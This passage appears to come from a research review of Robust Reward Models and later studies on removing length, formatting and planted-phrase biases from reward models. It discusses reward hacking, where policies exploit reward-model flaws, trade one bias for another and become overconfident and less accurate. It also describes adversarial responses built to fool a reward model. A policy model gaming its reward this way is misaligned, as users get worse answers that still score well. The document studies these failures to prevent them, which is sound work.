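The policies also let us test the loophole in RRM's augmented pairs that would let a reward model keep its length bias whenever both responses are on topic.

Training on off-topic pairs evidently changed how the model compares on-topic ones, judging by the length of the policies' responses. Meng and colleagues measured 1,571 characters for the untuned model. The RM's policy writes 54% more than that, and the RRM's policy writes 10% more. The training data alone can't show this change, because the augmentation rules dilute the original bias toward longer winners whatever the model learns. That bias comes mostly from three of the eight datasets, SHP, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

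It is harder to say whether the augmentation removed the length bias or offset it. The non-contextual pairs that survive the filter probably lean toward shorter winners, so they may train the RRM to penalize length slightly, which would cancel the preference for length it learns from the original data. Removing the neutral pairs changed the mean length by a single character, which fits this explanation. A more direct test would measure accuracy on human-labeled pairs in which the shorter response won, as Chen, Zhu and colleagues did for *ODIN*.

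To test an artifact other than length, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the winning responses in the original data and trained a new RM and a new RRM. They then sampled 8 or 64 responses from Gemma-2-9b-it for each AlpacaEval-2 prompt, added the same phrase to the start of each response with a probability of 5, 10, 20 or 50%, and counted how often each reward model's top choice contained it.

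A reward model that ignores the phrase would choose it at the rate of insertion. One that always picks a response with the phrase, if there is one, would choose it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N,$$

where $p$ is the insertion rate. At a rate of 5%, that is 34% for N = 8 and 96% for N = 64. The RRM chose the phrase less often than the RM did, and the difference appears for both values of N. The results are plotted as curves, without a table of values.

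In a second test, Liu and colleagues put 10% of the winning responses entirely in bold and then added an emoji to the end of 10%. When they inserted the emoji into new samples at the same four rates, the RRM again chose responses with it less often. They did not insert bold type into the samples, so the test shows that the RRM resists an emoji when the training data contain two artifacts, but does not measure whether it resists bold type.

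The planted-phrase tests are the best evidence for RRM's central idea. They don't rely on a GPT-4 judge, and they compare on-topic responses. A reward model could have kept its preference for the phrase in these comparisons, because the phrase still appears only in the winning responses of the original pairs. RRM training at least weakened that preference without using any information about the phrase.

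The planted artifacts are easier to remove than many natural ones because they were inserted at random, regardless of response quality. Length, lists and bold headings often accompany better answers, so a reward model has to separate these features from quality instead of ignoring a fixed string.

### More samples and a smaller reward model

Liu and colleagues compared best-of-8 with best-of-64 on AlpacaEval-2, which is the closest they came to plotting true quality against optimization, as Gao and colleagues did. Gemma-2-9b-it generated all the samples, including those that the 2B reward models ranked.

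| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate, N = 8 (%) | Length-controlled win rate, N = 64 (%) | Mean length, N = 8 → 64 (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM, 9B | 36.87 | 40.52 | 3,072 → 2,992 |
| RRM, 9B | 47.68 | 62.82 | 1,770 → 1,770 |
| RM, 2B | 44.21 | 47.32 | 2,264 → 2,316 |
| RRM, 2B | 54.37 | 60.42 | 1,749 → 1,870 |

The RRM wins at both sizes, and its lead grows with more samples. For the 9B models, the lead doubles from 11 points to 22. Raw win rates also favor the RRM (63.03% to 57.62% for best-of-64 with the 9B models), so its advantage here does not depend entirely on the length adjustment. Performance does not decline between 8 and 64 samples for any of the four reward models.

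The smaller RM selected better responses than the larger one by about 7 points, and much shorter ones, even though its RewardBench average is almost 10 points lower. RewardBench accuracy evidently predicts poorly what happens when a policy exploits a reward model, so the policy results matter more than the RewardBench gain from 80.61% to 84.15%.

Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile with the scores of the untuned model. If a random sample from Gemma-2-9b-it wins about 50% of the time, the response the 9B RRM ranks highest among eight samples is slightly worse than a random one, while the one it ranks highest among 64 is much better. This is odd because the first few samples normally bring the largest gains. The responses the 9B RM selects at N = 8 are also almost twice as long as the 1,571 characters that Meng and colleagues measured, which is a large increase for a choice among only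 eight responses. Liu and colleagues may have used sampling settings that gave longer or more varied text. Their untuned baseline could then be lower than 50%, which would make the best-of-64 result an even larger improvement.

Even 64 samples put little optimization pressure on a reward model compared with the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues used, or with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues chose DPO for a stable evaluation and did not run PPO. They trained their DPO policies on a fixed set of responses from the starting model. PPO generates and scores new responses throughout training, so it could expose flaws in the RRM that never appear among five samples from Gemma-2-9b-it.

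## What later studies found

At least four later studies have used RRM as a baseline. Each proposed a rival method, which the researchers had more reason to tune than RRM. All four changed the training data, and most changed the model or the loss, so they test whether RRM works in other settings rather than whether its original results can be reproduced exactly.

### RewardBench by category

Srivastava and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published CROME at ICLR 2026. CROME uses a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to list five qualities that matter for a given question, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, and then to rewrite answers one quality at a time. The model may remove a key fact from the preferred answer or add a missing explanation to the rejected one, changing as little else as possible. CROME labels the better version the winner. Both versions are on topic,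 so these pairs are harder than RRM's non-contextual pairs.

Adding an explanation also makes an answer longer, so the rewrites could teach a new length bias. To counter this, CROME takes two answers to the same question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Some of RRM's neutral pairs have the same form. Neither these pairs nor CROME's ties prevent a model from rewarding bullet points when both answers are relevant.

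Lu and colleagues developed CARP, which measures how well a prompt can be predicted from its response. A decoder receives only the response and predicts a numerical representation of the prompt. A small error suggests that the response addresses what the user asked. The training data contain four responses per prompt, so the decoder learns what they have in common instead of their individual styles. The measure scored an original answer above a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases, but it scored preferred responses above rejected ones only 48.7% of the time, which is about chance. CARP adds this signal to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

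Both teams trained RRM on far fewer pairs than the original 700,000. Srivastava and colleagues used about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, with three base models and both pairwise and Bradley–Terry reward models. Lu and colleagues used 70,000 pairs from the original mixture and only Bradley–Terry models. They kept RRM's recommended settings where they could, but reported CARP at its best-performing weight.

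The table shows how many percentage points RRM gained or lost against the ordinary RM in each run. It omits the Chat category, which never changed by more than 1.4 points.

| Rival method in the study | Reward model | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 | +3.5 |
| None (original) | Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | +6.5 | 0.0 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
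| CROME | Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| CROME | Gemma-2-9B, Bradley–Terry | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 | +4.3 |
| CROME | Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | +12.0 | +1.3 | +2.2 | +3.9 |
| CROME | Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley–Terry | +13.4 | +4.4 | +3.3 | +5.5 |
| CROME | Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | +10.4 | +5.6 | +32.6 | +12.5 |
| CROME | Gemma-2-2B, Bradley–Terry | +11.1 | −0.1 | −5.9 | +1.4 |
| CARP | Gemma-2-9B, Bradley–Terry | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 | +1.3 |
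| CARP | Gemma-2-2B, Bradley–Terry | +2.4 | −14.3 | +13.3 | 0.0 |

Chat Hard improved in all ten runs, so this part of the original result is solid. Reasoning fell at both sizes in the original experiments but rose in seven of the eight later runs. Safety rose in some runs and fell in others. The largest average gain is mostly due to a failed baseline, because the 2B pairwise RM scored only 46.74% on Reasoning, below chance.

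Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences between the ordinary RMs. The original 9B RRM and Lu and colleagues' version score similarly on Chat Hard (66% and 68%), Safety (84% and 81%) and Reasoning (91% for both). The ordinary RMs differ by more than 10 points on Chat Hard (52% and 63%), Safety (79% and 90%) and Reasoning (95% and 83%). The two 2B RRMs agree less closely.

One possible reason is the length of training. With 60,000 pairs and batches of 256, the ordinary RM in the CROME study received about 230 updates, while the augmented data allowed roughly 3.5 times as many. The extra updates alone might improve the Reasoning score when the baseline has seen so little data. Chance also matters, since the 9B Bradley–Terry RM's Safety score had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across three runs, about as large as RRM's gain in that category.

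The large Safety losses in the CARP study may also have to do with how Lu and colleagues handled ties. A standard Bradley–Terry loss has no label for a tie, so they penalized the squared difference between the two rewards. If $\Delta$ is that difference, the two possible tie losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CROME}}=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{squared}}=\Delta^2.$$

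The slope of CROME's loss never exceeds ½, however far apart the rewards are. The slope of the squared loss is $2\Delta$, so it pushes hardest on the pairs that the model separates most. When a neutral pair contains a refusal and a dangerous answer, the squared loss could erase a large, justified gap between their rewards. This is a hypothesis, since neither study varied the tie loss alone.

The advantages of CROME and CARP over RRM also differ by category. With the 9B pairwise model, the RewardBench averages are 81.22% for the RM, 82.54% for RRM and 87.84% for CROME. CROME leads RRM by 12.4 points on Safety and 7.1 on Reasoning but by only 1.3 on Chat Hard, where RRM scores higher in three of the other five settings. This pattern would be expected if RRM teaches relevance but not accuracy or safety, which CROME can teach directly through its rewrites. CROME needs about ten rewrites per original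 pair, whereas RRM needs no new text. CARP's 9B average is 1 point above RRM's, but RRM does better on Reasoning at both model sizes.

### When style and quality conflict

reWordBench changes the text of RewardBench examples in ways that should not affect which response is better. It adds typos or irrelevant code, paraphrases the text, or puts the comment "# bad" after each line of a correct program. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark from its published description because the data were not available.

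On these altered examples, the 9B pairwise RM scored 59.97%, RRM 64.68% and CROME 72.71%. RRM's gain over the RM was 4.7 points, compared with 1.3 on the unaltered examples, so accuracy on unaltered examples understates its benefit here. For the Bradley–Terry models, the two gains were about equal. CROME's lead depends partly on which language model writes its training examples. When Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini, CROME scored 67.90%, and its lead over RRM shrank from 8 points to 3.

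Srivastava and colleagues also tried a kind of tie that could close RRM's loophole. They rewrote a rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping its own style, then labeled the two answers a tie for the original question. This version of CROME did best on reWordBench, while the version with off-topic ties did best on RewardBench. This supports the idea that a model learns to ignore style more reliably when it is trained on ties between relevant answers. However, the rewrites did not match the content perfectly, so some pairs were wrongly labeled as ties.

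Every version of CROME with ties beat the version without them. In RRM's ablation, by contrast, removing the neutral pairs had no clear effect. Ties may help CROME more because its rewrites introduce new differences in length and style, which the ties counteract.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, tested an RRM-style procedure on five reward models released by other developers. They fine-tuned each one on a different preference dataset, mixed with additional pairs as in RRM. They describe the added pairs as preferred–rejected pairs, so they probably left out the ties.

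Their benchmarks focus on cases in which style favors the worse response:

- **RM-Bench-Hard** pairs a better response in a plainer style with a worse one in a more elaborate style.
- **Arena-StyleConflict** contains 1,000 pairs from real user votes. The losing response is at least 30% longer than the winner and has at least as much Markdown formatting.
- **JudgeBiasBench** covers seven superficial qualities, including length, assertiveness and flattery of the user.

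| Accuracy before → after RRM-style fine-tuning (%) | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 59.96 → 65.29 | 22.90 → 30.20 | 73.93 → 77.28 |
| GRM-3B | 48.93 → 52.50 | 36.20 → 40.30 | 70.10 → 76.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.64 → 49.08 | 20.30 → 27.50 | 63.19 → 63.53 |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.25 → 60.84 | 50.70 → 48.90 | 57.82 → 62.33 |
| GRM-8B | 50.89 → 56.02 | 34.10 → 41.20 | 70.06 → 78.39 |
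| Mean | 52.53 → 56.75 | 32.84 → 37.62 | 67.02 → 71.58 |

Accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 cases, and the average gain on each benchmark was 4 to 5 points. The exception was InternLM2-7B on Arena-StyleConflict, the only model that started above chance there. Mean accuracy on the safety part of RM-Bench-Hard rose from 84.67% to 87.29%, so there was no general loss of safety.

These results bear on the loophole because the benchmarks compare responses to the same prompt. The effect of training on off-topic pairs seems to carry over only partly to such comparisons. A reward model that ignored length and formatting should choose the users' favorite at least half the time, but the average on Arena-StyleConflict is still only 38% after fine-tuning. Some of the improvement may also come from the new preference data, since Liu, Miao and colleagues did not fine-tune a control model on those data alone.

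BiasReducer, the method they promote, edits only the reward model's final layer, which computes the score. It raised the means to 60.84%, 50.79% and 73.89%, well above RRM on the first two benchmarks. It used information that RRM did not, including a list of seven biases to correct. It also used the benchmark responses, though not the users' choices, to select which corrections to apply. Even so, RRM-style fine-tuning did better on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models.

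### Choosing and training responses

Srivastava and colleagues had each 9B pairwise reward model pick the best of N responses from Gemma-2-9b-it to each of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, and GPT-4 compared the picks. At N = 32, CROME's pick beat the ordinary RM's in 44.8% of cases and lost in 21.9%. Against RRM's pick, it won in 45.5% and lost in 22.0%. The margins were almost equal at N = 4 too. If RRM picked clearly better responses than the ordinary RM, CROME should have had a smaller lead over RRM. The similar margins therefore suggest that RRM brought little or no gain over the ordinary RM, although the study did not compare the two directly.

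This conflicts less with the original best-of-64 result than it seems to, because most of RRM's lead there came from length control. The CROME study used GPT-4's verdicts without length control, so RRM got no credit for shorter answers of similar quality.

In this setting, RRM scored 2.8 points lower than the RM on RewardBench's Safety category, but a test with harmful prompts from WildGuardTest eases the concern that it would select less safe responses. When choosing among N = 32 samples, RRM selected a response that complied with the harmful request 41.7% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the RM and 39.4% for CROME. All three rates were about 32 to 33% at N = 2, so choosing from more samples made the output less safe with all three reward models.

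Bukharin, Qian and colleagues at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech tested RRM with online reinforcement learning in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025). They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models on the human preference dataset HelpSteer2, and tried RRM with two, three and five times the original amount of data. They then used each reward model to train a Llama policy of the same size and tracked its progress on 128 held-out prompts, using two large language models and a 70-billion-parameter reward model as judges.

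Adv-RM, a later method, trains a second policy to find responses that the reward model under attack scores highly but another reward model scores very low. It then uses about 1,000 of these as losing responses in the next round of reward model training. Policies trained with the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with ordinary RLHF.

Bukharin and colleagues call RRM "quite a strong baseline" but found training with Adv-RM much more stable. They report the RRM results only as plotted curves. Their praise is good evidence that RRM helps in reinforcement learning as well as in DPO, because they are a rival team. Adv-RM takes about three times as much computing time as ordinary RLHF. Bukharin and colleagues suggest combining it with RRM.

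They also tried RRM's off-topic responses as an attack, and these never fooled an ordinary reward model on any of 128 prompts. RRM's non-contextual pairs may therefore seldom correct an outright mistake, but they could still help by making the reward model give more weight to relevance relative to style.

### When one bias replaces another

A policy may still exploit other flaws in a reward model that relies less on length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting one bias can push a policy toward another, because unwanted features tend to occur together and each partly indicates quality.

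They demonstrate this with a length penalty. A policy based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained for 600 steps of reinforcement learning against a Skywork reward model, which was modified to

$$\tilde R(x,y)=R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tokens}}}{100}.$$

They ran four random seeds for each of three penalties, $\lambda=0$, 4 and 8.

| Result | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
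| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change. The penalty did not change accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so an evaluation that relied on MMLU would have missed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, while reward models tend to score confident answers higher. That explains the higher confidence better than it explains the 15-point loss of accuracy, some of which might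 come from leaving out useful intermediate steps.

Two theorems address how to detect such a failure. Lamparth and colleagues first construct four cases that look identical on a fixed benchmark. The cases share the same original reward, corrected reward, true reward and response features, and differ only in the policy's starting point. After training, one case is a clean success, one improves but gains a new bias, one swaps one bias for another without improving, and one loses quality through overcorrection. No score computed from the benchmark can distinguish these cases, even if it uses the true reward.

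The other theorem gives a sufficient test, in which evaluators examine the responses of policies trained with and without the correction and measure both true quality and every unwanted feature on an agreed list. The theorem follows almost directly from how the paper defines the four outcomes, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a mathematical result. The impossibility result is stronger, but it relies on constructed cases and does not show how often real benchmarks are misleading.

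The RewardBench, reWordBench and BiasReducer results provide only limited evidence about RRM because they all come from testing reward models on fixed sets of responses. A related experiment shows that pooled statistics, such as the balance of artifacts in RRM's training data, can hide bias. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published length correction that cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter answers, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length bias in either direction.

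Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published remedies and found none with enough evidence to certify a clean success. They list both RRM and CROME as "not certified". For RRM, this means that the evidence is incomplete, not that the method failed. They acknowledge that RRM's policy improved on AlpacaEval-2, but the experiment used a single starting model and measured no feature of the policy's responses except length.

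They also say that RRM fits their scheme loosely, because it targets every prompt-independent artifact at once. This breadth should protect it from the particular substitution in their experiment. A confident tone is a feature of the response alone, so RRM's augmented pairs balance it just as they balance length. The loophole still applies to both tone and length.

Reward hacking is more likely to exploit biases that depend on the prompt. RRM does not balance agreement with the user, and an answer that echoes the user's opinion is clearly on topic. RRM might even strengthen a preference for repeating the prompt, because shared words make it easy to recognize which response belongs to which prompt. Bukharin and colleagues found that a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. That model was not trained with RRM, so the example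 shows only that the flaw is possible.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two starting policies and tracking length, confidence and agreement with the user. For RRM, it would be sensible to track repetition of the prompt too. Developers can train an RRM without listing its possible biases, but they would need such a list to check whether the policy has learned to exploit a new one.
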